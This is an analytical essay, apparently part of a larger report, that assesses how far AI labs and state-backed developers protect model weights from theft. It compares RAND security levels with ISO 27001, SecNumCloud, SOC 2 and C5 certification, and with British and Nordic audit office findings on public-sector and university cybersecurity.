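The Washington Times (2024) reported in June that some leading American labs had "pitiful" protection against espionage. Its source was Gladstone AI, a firm that advises federal agencies and had met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others. In April 2025 the same firm wrote a report on data centres, which it circulated in the White House before releasing a redacted version. According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, attackers could steal or spy on models, and fairly cheap sabotage could disable a data centre for months.

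Both warnings agree with the December 2026 ratings that state attackers could get through. This is weaker support than it seems, because they came from one firm and almost any account of commercial security would reach that conclusion. The warnings would have agreed with an estimate that the labs were at either SL1 or SL3.

The estimates differ more on less capable attackers. "Pitiful" hardly describes a company at or near SL3. Perhaps the labs improved between 2024 and 2026, or the newspaper's word was harsher than the evidence supported, or the insiders were thinking only of foreign spies. Without a security level from 2024 for comparison, nobody can tell how much progress the labs made. The 2025 report also covered sabotage, which RAND's scale leaves out, so a lab could have greatly improved its weight security without making its data centres any harder to disable.

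### The labs as a yardstick

The best available estimate, which covers only model weights, places OpenAI and Anthropic between a strong SL2 and SL3 in late 2026. Rosen's view supports the lower part of that range. Google DeepMind has no comparable estimate, so claims about "the leading labs" should normally refer only to OpenAI and Anthropic. The estimate will also become outdated, since Anthropic says it is investing heavily to improve and attackers are improving too. A 2028 assessment of a state-backed developer should therefore not be compared with a 2026 rating.

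This sets a lower bar than many people would expect. The commercial labs cannot keep out the strongest intelligence agencies, so a state-backed developer can match them without doing so either. The signs worth looking for are therefore those that separate SL2 from SL3, such as weights held in a few central places, strict limits on what can leave those places, and very few people able to copy the weights. Evidence that a developer is vulnerable to China or the United States would be almost no help in judging whether it is worse protected than Anthropic.

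The estimate is wide, which limits the comparisons it can support. If the public record puts a state-backed developer at about SL2 or SL3, a report can conclude only that its level is similar to the labs' or that nobody can tell the difference. Only evidence of a much lower or higher level would support a ranking. An unencrypted copy of an unreleased model on a staff laptop would be clear evidence of a lower level, while a network whose hardware physically limits all outgoing data, guarded by around a hundred security specialists, would be evidence of a higher one.

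Two developers at the same security level would still face different risks if one had a weaker model. The strongest states are more likely to direct a top-priority operation at the best model in the world than at one that lags it by a year or two, so the same defences may protect the weaker model for longer. To compare the defences themselves on the same basis, someone would need to apply RAND's list to a state-backed developer, knowing at least as much about it as Rosen and the reviewers knew about the labs.

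## What a security certificate covers

A security certificate is the easiest public evidence of protection to find, because organisations put certificates on their websites. It records that an auditor checked part of an organisation against a published set of requirements. ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security, lets the organisation choose which part is audited and many of the controls. SecNumCloud, a French government scheme, has far more specific requirements but applies only to cloud services.

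### How ISO 27001 certification works

ISO 27001 describes a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routine checks an organisation uses to protect its information. The organisation starts by setting the system's scope. This can be the whole company, one data centre or a single product, provided the organisation has considered how the part inside the scope depends on the parts outside it.

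The organisation then assesses its risks. The standard requires a consistent method but lets the organisation choose that method and the threshold below which a risk is acceptable. The organisation can reduce a risk, avoid it, share it with an insurer or accept it, and managers have to approve whatever risk remains. A developer could therefore conclude that it cannot afford to stop an intelligence agency from copying its weights, record that risk as accepted and still obtain the certificate.

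To reduce the other risks, the organisation selects controls and checks its selection against an annex to the standard, which lists 93 controls in the 2022 edition. It records its selection in a Statement of Applicability, with reasons for leaving out any control in the annex. The controls are general. For example, one requires measures against data leaking from systems that handle sensitive information, but sets no limit on how much data may leave or how fast.

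An outside certification body then audits the organisation. Its auditors first review the documents, and later interview staff and sample records to see whether people follow the documents. The organisation must correct serious failings before it gets the certificate. A national accreditation body checks the auditors. In France this is Cofrac, which has accredited LNE, a testing organisation that also evaluates providers for the French cybersecurity agency. Firms without accreditation can issue certificates too, so the accreditation mark is worth looking for.

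An ISO 27001 certificate usually runs for three years, with a smaller surveillance audit every year, according to Salesforce's *ISO 27001* page. Salesforce, a software company, has several certificates, including one for its messaging service Slack, and lists the Statements of Applicability as separate documents. Many organisations show these statements only to customers, so the public can often see that an organisation passed but not which controls its certificate covers.

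These auditors see much more than the public does. Within the certificate's scope, they compare documents with practice, which Brundage and colleagues think auditors cannot do at the lowest of the assurance levels they define. Very little of this appears in the certificate, which doesn't record how comfortably the organisation passed, what weaknesses the auditors found or which risks the managers accepted.

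### Where the scope stops

According to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, the company's ISO 27001 certificate covers the management system for three products it sells: the API (which lets other companies' software use its models), ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. The description does not mention the computers that train new models, the research code or the storage of unreleased weights.

OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated in July, has a longer list. It includes ChatGPT for Healthcare, the coding assistant Codex and two versions for the American government, but again only products. On another page, OpenAI writes that an independent auditor evaluated the infrastructure supporting its API and business products. Running a model requires a copy of its weights on or near the servers, so the auditors probably looked at some machines that hold the weights of released models. An unreleased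 model could be stored on systems the auditors had no reason to examine.

A careless reader could misread a Microsoft certificate, Schellman's *Certificate of Registration* (2024), in two other ways. The 21-page document certifies Microsoft only for a stated scope, but it names Microsoft Corporation as the holder, which could suggest that Schellman, the auditing firm, certified the whole company. The certificate also expired on 17 June 2026, but a copy is still on the sustainability website of Osotspa, a Thai drinks company.

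The Osotspa copy is an example of a customer publishing its supplier's certificate. A developer that rents computers from a certified cloud company can do the same. The certificate would be evidence about the cloud company's buildings, staff and software, but not about how many of the developer's own engineers can copy the weights or whether one of them keeps a copy on a laptop.

For a certificate to cover model training, its scope would need to name the sites and include wording such as "the training, storage and release of language models". "Provision of the API" would not be enough. Phrases like "the systems supporting our AI services" are harder to judge, because a training cluster arguably supports the service, though customers never use it. When the wording is unclear, it is safer to assume that the auditors did not examine training, since a developer that had paid for such an audit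 would have good reason to mention it.

### SecNumCloud

ANSSI, the French government's cybersecurity agency, runs SecNumCloud, a qualification scheme for cloud services. A provider applies to ANSSI, and an approved evaluation centre then audits the service. LSTI, one of these centres, describes the division of work in *SecNumCloud, one of Europe's most demanding security standards*. An ANSSI officer has to approve the audit plan. The centre then sends ANSSI its findings, any failures to comply and references to the evidence, and ANSSI decides whether the service qualifies. Under ISO 27001, by contrast, the auditing firm that the organisation hired also issues the certificate.

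Accounts of how many requirements a provider must meet differ widely. The defence company Thales writes of "hundreds". Vincent Strubel, ANSSI's director general, told a parliamentary inquiry in April 2026 that there were 1,200 control points, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 35* (2026). The current reference document, ANSSI's *Prestataires de services d’informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022), contains 278 lettered items, of which 261 are binding and 17 are recommendations that auditors do not verify. Strubel's number probably counts individual checks. LSTI explains that ANSSI's evaluation grid lists the minimum checks for each requirement, and 1,200 checks would average between four and five per requirement.

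The requirements follow the structure of ISO 27001's annex, but ANSSI warns that the two are not equivalent. The main difference is that a provider must meet every binding requirement within its chosen scope and can't drop one because it considers the risk small. Many requirements are specific. For example, administrators must work on computers used for nothing else, and anyone entering a server room must give two kinds of proof of identity, such as a badge and a fingerprint. The provider must keep security logs for at least six months, deal with alarms at least daily and physically separate its live systems from those used for development. An auditor approved by ANSSI must examine the service every year, and the audit programme must include attack tests on any management interface reachable from the internet.

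Rules added in 2022 limit the reach of foreign law. The provider must have its headquarters in the European Union. Shareholders based outside the Union may hold at most 24 percent each and 39 percent together, and may not have a veto or appoint most of the board. A supplier from outside the Union must have no technical means of obtaining customers' data, and the provider must be able to keep the service running without that supplier.

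Strubel said SecNumCloud uses ownership rules instead of relying on technology because encryption does not protect against the Cloud Act, an American law that can oblige companies under American jurisdiction to hand over data held abroad. Encryption helps even less against a government that orders a company to switch a service off. RAND's scale does not grade protection against such legal demands, so for a state-backed developer that fears them, SecNumCloud addresses a risk that even a high security level might leave open. But the rules are aimed at governments outside Europe, and they don't stop the French state from asking a French provider for data or a French developer for its model.

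According to ANSSI, qualification gives customers contractual promises that the provider will not read their data, but no strong technical guarantee. Customers who want more have to encrypt the data and keep the keys themselves. That works for stored weights but is harder for weights in use, because ordinary servers need the decrypted numbers to run the model. ANSSI also notes that virtualisation, software that lets several customers share a machine, is not equivalent to physical separation. It describes the intended security level as suitable for data whose loss would have "significant" consequences, but qualification does not permit a provider to handle classified information.

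### The French rule of April 2026

Since 17 April 2026, French ministries, state agencies and six named public interest groups have had to use qualified clouds, or ones with an equivalent European certification, for particularly sensitive data they entrust to private providers. The rule, summarised in Digital Policy Alert's *Decree No. 2026-272 on sensitive data protection in cloud services* (2026), implements a law from May 2024. A project already under way with another provider can get an exemption that is renewable every year until a compliant French service is available, and then one of up to 18 months. Mondaq reported that the prime minister had already reminded officials in a February circular to use SecNumCloud for such data, including health records.

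The rule depends on who owns the data and who processes it, so it applies to AI developers only indirectly. A ministry that used a private cloud to adapt a language model on sensitive files would need a qualified one. A company that trains a model on its own machines with text from the web would not be covered, even if the French government had chosen it as a partner. A public laboratory that used a state supercomputer would not be covered either, because the rule concerns private clouds.

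A rule like this raises the minimum standard for everyone, but it also makes the certificate less useful for telling careful providers from careless ones. While certification is voluntary, the providers that seek it tend to already take security seriously. Once public customers have to require it, less careful providers have a strong reason to spend as little as they can on passing the audit.

### S3NS and Mistral on Outscale

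On 17 December 2025 ANSSI qualified the cloud service Cloud de confiance S3NS. ANSSI's *Décision de qualification d’un service* (2025) names Thales Cloud Sécurisé as the legal provider and covers three types of service: rented machines and storage, platforms on which customers run their own software, and tools for running containers (programs packaged with everything they need). It does not cover finished applications, such as a ready-made chatbot, which are a fourth type in ANSSI's scheme. The decision is valid for three years and confirms that the service protects customers against non-European law.

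Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification* describes S3NS as a joint venture with Google, in which Google supplies the technology and S3NS runs it. S3NS sends each Google update to a quarantine area without customer data, analyses the code automatically and observes how the new version behaves before deciding whether to install it. About five million components change each year, or almost 14,000 a day, so software has to do nearly all of the checking. These checks should catch crude tampering, but it is much less certain that they would catch a flaw that a skilled agency had hidden in one component. Strubel told the inquiry that attackers increasingly get in through their victims' suppliers.

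If a ministry ran a language model on machines rented from S3NS, S3NS would control who can enter the data centre and administer the hardware, keep other customers separate and resist an American demand for the files. But the ministry would remain responsible for the operating system, the application and most of the settings. If it gave the model's administrator account a weak password, S3NS would still be fully compliant. Thales wrote that managed AI services, where S3NS would run more of the model's software itself, were still to come.

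A qualification can cover only part of what a provider sells. In May 2025 ANSSI qualified another provider, Cloud Temple, but only for rented infrastructure. The annex to ANSSI's *Décision de qualification d'un service* (2025) excludes any managed services that Cloud Temple sells alongside that infrastructure, as well as access through apps instead of a browser or a programming interface. A customer that paid Cloud Temple to administer its systems would therefore be using an unqualified service along with the qualified infrastructure.

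Mistral's models are available on the qualified cloud of Outscale, a brand of the French software company Dassault Systèmes. In *OUTSCALE enriches its offering with Mistral Embed & Mistral Medium*, Deun presents Mistral Embed, which turns texts into numbers for searching, and Mistral Medium, the general model whose weights Mistral keeps private. He calls Outscale the only public cloud operator with the current version of the qualification, but that is no longer true. Customers can install the models from a ready-made package in minutes.

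The qualification protects the documents that customers send to the model, and the same locks, logs and vetted administrators protect the copy of Mistral Medium on Outscale's machines. The qualification does not cover Mistral's offices, its code, the computers it used to train the model, or the copies it keeps with other cloud companies. Customers who run the package on machines they rent may also have some control over the storage that holds the weights. How easily they could copy the weights would then depend on how Mistral built the package, which ANSSI's qualification does not cover.

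Hosting on a certified cloud can make the weights as a whole easier to steal. RAND's SL3 requires weights to be kept in a few central places, and each new host adds one. As a rough illustration, if a company keeps its weights in four places and a thief has an independent 2 percent chance per year of stealing them from each, the overall risk is about 7.8 percent per year. Adding a fifth, certified host with half the usual risk raises it to about 8.7 percent. A long list of qualified clouds offering a developer's private model may therefore be a slightly bad sign for the security of the weights, though it benefits customers.

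### Certified controls beside RAND's

Certified controls and RAND's lists cover many of the same subjects. The main difference is that RAND often gives a number or requires a physical barrier.

| Subject | ISO 27001 | SecNumCloud | RAND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of copies | Inventory of information and equipment | Inventory of equipment and software; customer data stored in the EU | SL3: a few central places |
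| People with access | Rules for powerful accounts, with no maximum | Yearly review of access rights; stricter background checks for powerful administrators | SL3: no more than 20 people can copy the weights |
| Outgoing data | Measures against leaks, with no set rate | Inspection of the provider's own outgoing data, such as bills and logs | SL3: limit enforced by software; SL4: by hardware, at perhaps 5 percent of the weights' size per year |
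| Security staff | Assigned responsibilities | A head of information security and a head of physical security | SL3: two dozen people or 5 percent of staff, whichever is larger; SL4: about 100 |

The row on outgoing data is the most important one for weights. SecNumCloud requires the provider to be able to inspect what leaves its infrastructure and remove anything confidential. ANSSI is concerned here with the provider's own bills and logs, which could reveal something about customers. Unlike RAND's limit, the rule does not require the provider to slow down a customer's downloads. The contract must also let customers take back all their data when they leave. Easy export protects a ministry from being tied to one supplier, but someone guarding a 344-gigabyte file of weights wants export to be difficult.

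Both schemes allow a developer to do more than they require. A company could adopt RAND's SL3 list to address the risk of theft, include every item in its Statement of Applicability and have an ISO 27001 auditor check them. Its certificate would look the same as one held by a company that had done the minimum. Only the scope and the Statement could show the difference, so they are more useful to an outsider than the certificate.

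### SOC 2 and C5

OpenAI and Anthropic also have SOC 2 reports, which follow criteria from the American accountants' professional body. An accounting firm examines the company's security controls and, if the company chooses, its controls for matters such as confidentiality or availability. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a given date, while the more informative Type II report covers whether they worked over a period. OpenAI's portal lists a Type II report for six months of 2025 and a later one for the year to June 2026. These reports describe the auditors' tests and any exceptions they found, so a reader learns much more from them than from an ISO 27001 certificate. But only users with an account on the portal can get OpenAI's report, and its scope again consists of products.

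Germany's federal cybersecurity office, the BSI, publishes C5, a catalogue of criteria for cloud services. An auditor reports on how the provider meets them, much as with SOC 2. The provider also has to explain where it processes data, which country's law applies and how it handles requests from government investigators. Customers can therefore learn about the provider's exposure to foreign law, whereas SecNumCloud excludes providers that are too exposed. Both schemes cover services for customers, so a developer that only trains models and publishes the weights would have little reason to seek either.

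### Whether certified organisations have fewer incidents

Even a badly matched certificate would be a useful proxy if organisations that hold it suffered fewer breaches. The best-known evidence concerns Cyber Essentials, a British government-backed scheme that requires much less than ISO 27001. It covers firewalls, secure settings, software updates, control of user accounts and protection against malicious software. The government publicises the finding that organisations with these controls make 92 percent fewer cyber insurance claims.

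The firms in this comparison chose whether to adopt the controls, so the gap between the two groups does not measure the controls' effect. Suppose careful firms had a 1 percent chance per year of making a claim, careless firms had a 12.5 percent chance, and only the careful firms took part. Participants would be 92 percent less likely to make a claim even if the scheme changed nothing.

That is a serious problem for a minister deciding whether to make the scheme compulsory. It matters less to an outsider who only wants to know whether a certificate holder is likely to be careful, because a certificate can be a sign of good security without causing it. The British figure is therefore encouraging for the outsider, though it would apply less well to a state-backed developer whose government had told it to get certified.

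A bigger problem is that insurance claims record the wrong kind of incident. Firms claim for losses they notice, such as a ransomware attack that stops work or a payment to a fraudster. An intelligence agency could copy a model's weights without disrupting the developer's work, and the developer might never find out. Even if the 92 percent reduction in claims were reliable, it would mostly reflect protection against the opportunistic criminals that RAND expects SL2 to stop, so it would be weak evidence about SL3 and almost none about SL4.

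Research on ISO 27001 helps even less, because much of it is about whether certified companies' profits or share prices rise. A company could gain customers from a certificate without becoming any harder to break into. SK Telecom held a security certificate when attackers stole its subscribers' data. Individual cases like this show that certified companies can suffer serious breaches, but not whether they suffer fewer than uncertified ones.

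### The commercial labs as a test

Anthropic lists an ISO 27001 certificate and both types of SOC 2 report on a page about its commercial products, and OpenAI has similar documents. But the December 2026 ratings put both companies at or just below SL3, so a state-backed developer's ISO 27001 certificate doesn't show that it is at SL4.

Two companies are too few to show much more, and since both have certificates, they can't show how developers without one compare. The certificates did not necessarily mislead anyone, because the OpenAI and Anthropic business products within their scopes may be as well run as the auditors found. The ratings concern the weights, so the difference between the certificates and the ratings may be the boundary mismatch that Brundage and colleagues warn about.

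People who rely on certificates, such as buyers who have to approve hundreds of suppliers, can reasonably argue that a certificate is useful evidence against basic neglect. An organisation can't easily pass an ISO 27001 audit if nobody is in charge of security, if former employees keep their accounts or if staff have no procedure for reporting a break-in. This evidence is especially useful when little else about a developer is public. It helps most in telling SL1 from SL2, where ordinary good practice matters most.

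Suppose, using made-up figures, that 90 percent of developers at SL2 or above hold a certificate covering their main systems, compared with 40 percent of those at SL1. If a developer seemed equally likely to be in either group, having the certificate would raise the probability that it is at SL2 or above from 50 percent to 69 percent. Not having one would lower the probability to 14 percent.

A missing certificate is much weaker evidence of poor security when the developer has no customers to satisfy. Companies usually seek ISO 27001 because business customers ask for it. A government institute that releases its models for free may never be asked, so it could be well protected but uncertified. A developer that does not sell a cloud service has nothing to submit for SecNumCloud qualification. Before drawing conclusions, an outsider should ask whether a careful organisation of the same kind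 would have wanted the certificate.

### What would settle the matter

A direct study would compare breaches at certified and uncertified organisations of similar size and industry, with the same effort to detect break-ins at both. If 5 percent of uncertified organisations and 2.5 percent of certified ones had a serious breach in a year, researchers would need about 900 organisations in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. There are far too few developers of large models for that. Insurers have enough customers, but their records would mostly cover ordinary companies and ordinary crime.

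A few thorough comparisons of AI developers would be more useful. Inspectors with inside access could score ten or twenty developers against RAND's list, without knowing which had certificates, and then check whether the certified ones scored higher. If certificates that cover training went with higher security levels and certificates for products did not, outsiders would know which kind to look for. If neither did, outsiders could stop counting certificates as evidence of security above SL2.

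Developers could make their certificates more informative by including training systems and weight storage in the scope and publishing that scope in full. They could also publish much of the Statement of Applicability, although it would be reasonable to withhold details such as the exact limits on outgoing data. Outsiders could then at least see whether an auditor had examined the systems that hold unreleased weights.

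## Audit office reports and the effect of government backing

A national audit office, the independent state body that examines public spending and systems, chooses what to examine, whereas an organisation seeking a security certificate hires the auditor and decides which part of its work to submit. The office can also demand internal documents and publish unflattering results, so outsiders sometimes learn things about state bodies that they rarely learn about private companies. None of the British, Norwegian, Swedish and Danish audits described below examined a national AI developer or its model weights, though another office may have done so, perhaps in a classified report. These four audits show how well similar organisations protect other things, and they are the best evidence on whether government backing improves security.

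### What an audit office can demand

Britain's *National Audit Act 1983* lets the Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office, examine how economically, efficiently and effectively a public body has used its resources. The auditor can see any document reasonably needed for the examination and require its holders to explain it. According to the National Audit Office's *The Comptroller and Auditor General powers* (2016), the auditor also decides whether and when to examine a body, and whether to report the results to Parliament.

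Outsiders seldom get this much access to a private AI developer, although some laws are starting to require outside audits. The British auditor's main restriction is that it may not question the merits of a policy in its examinations. For example, it could criticise a public institute for keeping unreleased weights on badly protected servers, but not the government's decision to publish the finished model.

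The bigger problem is that many state-backed developers could fall outside such a mandate. The table shows how the 1983 act applies to different kinds of developer, leaving out exceptions in other laws.

| Developer | Can the British auditor examine it? |
|---|---|
| Government department or agency | Yes |
| University that spends public money | Yes |
| Body whose members the government must appoint | Yes, if more than half its income comes from public funds |
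| State-owned company | Only if a law or an agreement with a minister opens its accounts to the auditor |
| Private company with a government grant | Only if the conditions of the grant allow it |
| Private company that sells to the government | Not under this act |

Suppose a private company receives £60 million in government grants and £40 million from customers. Most of its income is public, but the half-income rule covers only bodies that the government appoints, so the auditor has no automatic right to examine it. A minister could still make the auditor's access a condition of the grant. If the £60 million had instead paid for a service, such as a chatbot for civil servants, the act would not count it as public funding.

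The act also covers only documents that the audited body holds or controls. An institute that trains its models on rented cloud servers may have few records of how the cloud company protects those servers. Public Finance's *NAO gets right to roam through Whitehall* reports that the government promised in 2002 to give the auditor a legal right of access to contractors too, so the auditor can still get some access to private firms.

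Audit offices' powers differ between countries. Computer Weekly described a Norwegian audit, begun in 2020, that found shortcomings in cyber defence at several state-owned enterprises. The article's example, the energy regulator NVE, is a government directorate, so the case is weaker evidence about companies than it seems. Before drawing any conclusion from the lack of an audit, an outsider should check whether the country's audit office could have carried one out.

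### What the British auditors found

The National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025) covers ministries and the public bodies attached to them. Between May and October 2024 the auditors conducted 42 interviews and read unpublished papers, including threat assessments and submissions to ministers. They describe no attack tests of their own. Their technical evidence came from GovAssure, a checking scheme that the Cabinet Office's Government Security Group had started using in April 2023.

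Under GovAssure, 35 organisations assessed 72 IT systems that they considered critical, and independent reviewers then checked 58 of them. The organisations had largely overestimated their resilience, especially those with the least developed security. Across departments, the reviewers found weaknesses in basic controls such as keeping track of equipment, monitoring for attacks and planning how to respond to them. In April 2024 the security group told ministers that the risk to government was extremely high.

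The overestimates are useful for judging any developer that describes its own security. The British organisations could expect reviewers to check many of their answers, so they had little to gain by exaggerating and may not have known how weak their security was. A developer's sincere account of its defences could be wrong in the same way, and it deserves the least trust when there are already other signs of weak security.

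Departments chose which systems to assess, and most chose between one and three, so the 58 systems were not a random sample. GovAssure also left out legacy systems, meaning outdated ones still in use, because many of its controls would not apply to them. The government knew of at least 228 such systems in March 2024 and rated 63 of them as high risk. Departments had fully funded plans to deal with 49 of the high-risk systems, but with fewer than half of the 228 overall. The audit's findings on legacy systems are probably the least relevant to AI developers, which need recent processors to train large models, though their email and personnel systems may be as old as those of other organisations.

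The staffing findings are more relevant. One in three cybersecurity posts overall was vacant or temporarily filled, but in several departments more than half the security team's posts were vacant, and 70 percent of specialist security architects were temporary staff. The security group expected 751 unfilled cybersecurity posts in 2030 and thought its training and recruitment programmes could fill 399 of them if fully funded. As of January 2025, the government had only partly funded the programmes. An institute that hired on the same terms as these departments might struggle to assemble the security team that SL3 requires.

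In a case study, the auditors describe the October 2023 ransomware attack on the British Library. Criminals demanded about £600,000, and when the Library did not pay, they published around 600 gigabytes of stolen data. That is about 1.7 times the compressed size of A.X K2, so the size of the weights protects them only if someone limits large transfers or notices them in time. The Library's outdated network design had given the attackers wider access than a modern one would have. The Library was still rebuilding its systems in January 2025.

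Parliament's Committee of Public Accounts followed up the audit in *Government cyber resilience* (2025), published in May, and the government responded that September. A year later, according to *UK Government Shifts to Service-Led Cyber Governance After Audit* (Poireault, 2026), the civil service's deputy security chief, Breandán Knowlton-Hung, explained how the audit had forced the government to rethink its approach. The government consists of about 465 separate organisations, and central orders had achieved little where nobody was available to carry them out.

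The centre now offers services that local teams want to use. One scans thousands of public bodies for about a thousand kinds of weakness visible from the internet and tells the right people what to fix. Knowlton-Hung said this had cut the median time to fix flaws in internet domains from about 50 days to eight. He also said overall security scores were improving, though not fast enough for the threat. *Rewiring the state* (2026), the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's report from June, is harsher. It concludes that the government does not hold itself to the information security standards it needs.

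### Universities and research institutes

Universities resemble some state-backed developers, such as the consortium behind Apertus, more closely than ministries do. Three Nordic audit offices have examined how well such institutions protect research data. Norway's Riksrevisjonen went furthest, running penetration tests (authorised break-in attempts) on three research institutions for its report *Informasjonssikkerhet i forskning innenfor kunnskapssektoren*, completed in late 2023.

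According to Stortinget, the Norwegian parliament, the testers gained full control of the IT infrastructure at two of the institutions, and control of researchers' equipment and cloud storage at the third. The auditors also found that technical protections varied greatly across the sector and that many institutions had significant weaknesses.

Three successes in three attempts is a small but informative sample. If testers could get this far at only a third of research institutions, they would have about a 4 percent chance of succeeding at all three institutions chosen at random. The calculation would be misleading if the auditors had chosen institutions they already suspected were weak.

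Someone with full control of an institution's infrastructure could probably copy an unreleased checkpoint kept on an ordinary server, but a checkpoint on a supercomputer with separate accounts and its own network might be safe. To apply the Norwegian result to a university consortium, an outsider would need to know where the consortium keeps its weights.

Riksrevisjonen also found that the education ministry received little information on the sector's actual security and did not follow up on measures it had agreed for the sector. Government funding therefore does not guarantee that the government checks how well an organisation is protected.

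The Swedish National Audit Office's *Information security at higher education institutions* (2023) is a broader audit, covering the 24 institutions that conduct research in natural sciences, engineering and technology. Because the auditors did not pick out a few suspicious cases, their findings are better evidence about the sector as a whole than three Norwegian break-ins. The auditors concluded that the institutions lacked effective information security for research data that needs protection, and often did not know which data needed protecting or how to protect it. The office also reported that foreign intelligence activity against these institutions had intensified in recent years.

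A university that has not decided whether an unfinished model is sensitive is unlikely to store it in a special system. Research policy in Norway and Sweden also encourages universities to share their results. A consortium that plans to publish its weights may see little reason to restrict access to earlier versions, even those from before the safety training.

The Danish audit, numbered 8/2018, is much older but relevant to certificates. Rigsrevisionen, Denmark's audit office, notes that the country's five largest universities had chosen to follow ISO 27001, which was compulsory only for government institutions. The auditors reviewed security at three university departments. According to *Using private devices, local administrator privileges*, a summary of the main results from Poland's audit office, NIK, all five universities let researchers have administrator rights on their own computers,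 so they could install any software. All five also knew of cases in which someone had connected unknown hardware to the network.

Following ISO 27001 is not the same as being certified, but the Danish result is consistent with the limits of certification. The universities had central guidelines but did not control what researchers installed or plugged in, and an IT department can't keep model weights off laptops it has no record of.

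### What the public does not get to read

Audit offices do not publish everything they find. The public version of the Norwegian research audit leaves out some passages, including classified ones. That is reasonable, since a full account of how the testers got in would help future intruders, but it prevents outsiders from judging how hard the break-ins were. A break-in is much stronger evidence of weak security if the testers needed only a stolen password than if they needed months of work and a new software flaw.

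Governments can also withhold whole reports. In *‘Security so poor’ it ‘had to be hidden’*, newsinenglish.no reports that a Norwegian newspaper obtained an audit of national security that the government had kept from the public. The audit found that neither the police nor the armed forces could protect important buildings against terrorists. According to newsinenglish.no, the defence ministry had classified even a summary that the auditors had written for publication. Ministers insisted that security had improved since 2015, when the auditors did much of their research, but offered no evidence. If governments are more likely to suppress the worst reports, the published ones make state bodies look better than they are.

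The British audit left out public corporations and departments' suppliers, and covered only systems at "official", the lowest level of classification. A government that stored model weights on a network classified as secret might therefore protect them much better than the audit suggests. An institute that kept them on ordinary office systems would be more like the bodies the auditors studied.

Audits also go out of date. The British fieldwork ended in October 2024, and the fall from 50 days to eight shows how much a single measure can change within two years. Attackers have improved over the same period. A two-year-old audit is still reasonable evidence about an organisation's habits, such as whether it keeps track of its equipment, but poor evidence about whether it could stop an attack today.

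### Why audited bodies look worse

State bodies may look worse than companies partly because auditors have examined them. As an invented example, suppose 60 of 100 public bodies and 60 of 100 private companies have serious weaknesses. If audit offices examine all the public bodies and find nine in ten of the weak ones, the public learns of 54. If weaknesses at companies become public only after a breach or a leak, and this happens at one weak company in ten, the public learns of six. The public would then know of nine times as many weak public bodies as weak companies, although the two groups were equally secure.

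The leading commercial labs also look worse when examined closely, as the December ratings and the outside test of Anthropic's monitoring showed. It is fairer to compare a university's audit report with a company's test results, or with an admission like the one in Anthropic's risk report, than with a company's security page.

Audits are still useful despite the selection effect. When an audit covers the developer itself, outsiders can use the findings directly, and a good result from an auditor with full access to documents would be strong evidence in the developer's favour. Audits of similar bodies help set the starting estimate. After reading the Nordic reports, someone might reasonably put the chance that a university consortium protects its unreleased models well at 30 percent instead of 50. The 90-to-70 certificate from the earlier example would then raise the estimate only to about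 36 percent.

### Help from government agencies

Intelligence agencies could tell developers what they know about attackers. The opinion piece in The Cipher Brief proposes giving American AI developers classified threat briefings, which operators of critical infrastructure already receive. It also points to an Energy Department programme that gives electricity companies tailored help. But it lists the State Department among the recent victims of Chinese hackers, so close access to the best intelligence did not protect that department.

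Mitch and colleagues rated compulsory standards with government inspections highest for security. They rated voluntary collaboration of this kind low, because it would improve only certain areas and only at firms that chose to take part. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, but they come from people who favour government help. If they are right, a state-backed developer would gain more from a government that checks its security than from one that offers advice.

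Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, relays a December Axios report that the NSA reviews unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew. The US administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. Axios also reports that the labs still secure and police themselves, so an intelligence agency can know a lot about a developer's models without making the weights any safer.

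The British scanning service is the clearest documented case of useful help, because its effect has been measured. It deals with flaws that anyone can see from the internet, and fixing these matters most against the opportunistic attackers at RAND's lower levels. Help in defending against an intelligence agency would be different, and the agencies providing it have good reasons not to publicise it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether ANSSI or Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has given an AI developer substantial help, or whether the developer acted on it.

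The British audit gives some reason to doubt that available help gets used. The NCSC offers to help departments rehearse their response to an attack, but few accepted. Some departments did not understand how responsibilities were divided between the NCSC and the Government Security Group. About 32 percent of posts in the group's cyber directorate were vacant when it started in November 2022, and staff shortages limited the support it could give. If ministries could miss out on this help, an AI institute further from the centre of government easily could too.

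A developer in direct contact with an agency might do better, since an institute that trains a country's flagship model could get more attention than one of 465 public bodies. The audits do not rule this out, because they covered no such organisation.

### Breaches of government networks

On 1 December 2026 Canada's foreign minister, Anita Anand, gave details of a breach of her department's online export control system, which companies use to apply for permits to export controlled goods and technology. The breach affected about 4,600 people and organisations and some 125,000 documents, according to The Canadian Press' *Export data breach affected 4,600 people, organizations and 125,000 documents* (2026). It happened on 25 November, according to Xinhua's *Canada says 125,000 government files affected in cyber breach* (2026), and the Associated Press' *Canada Confirms Government Data Stolen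 in Cyberattack* (2026) reports that the attackers stole data.

The Canadian breach is a reason to doubt that ordinary government systems keep secrets safe. It also matters to private developers, because a company that files sensitive technical details with a ministry depends on the ministry's security. If a government asked a developer for a copy of its weights, the copy would be only as safe as the system that received it. But thousands of applicants could reach the breached system from the internet, and a store of weights doesn't need to be that exposed, so the breach is weak evidence of how well Canada could protect a single model.

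Companies suffer breaches too. On 17 November, eight days before the export control breach, Bell Canada confirmed that an "agentic threat actor", apparently a hacker using AI agents, had got into its internal systems. The intruder exposed business and residential customers' contact details, account numbers and service tickets, Xinhua reports. One breach on each side is too few to show whether the government or private industry is easier to break into.

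British figures can't settle that either. Central government reported up to 114 data breaches to the privacy regulator in the year to June 2024, compared with 65 the year before, but the rise could reflect better reporting. About 40 percent of the 777 serious incidents the NCSC handled in the year to August 2021 targeted the public sector. That share doesn't measure how often attackers succeed, because the NCSC chooses incidents by severity, and an attack on a hospital is more likely to count as severe than one on a shop. The National Audit Office's guide *Cyber security and resilience* (October 2025) notes that the NCSC had still not published a unified statistical analysis of threats to the public sector.

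The evidence does not support rating a developer's security higher because a government backs it. Ordinary public bodies have had serious, well-documented weaknesses, and the one clear success of central help was with basic flaws. There is also no good evidence that state-backed developers are worse protected than private ones of the same size, because nobody has examined both in the same way.

### A fairer comparison

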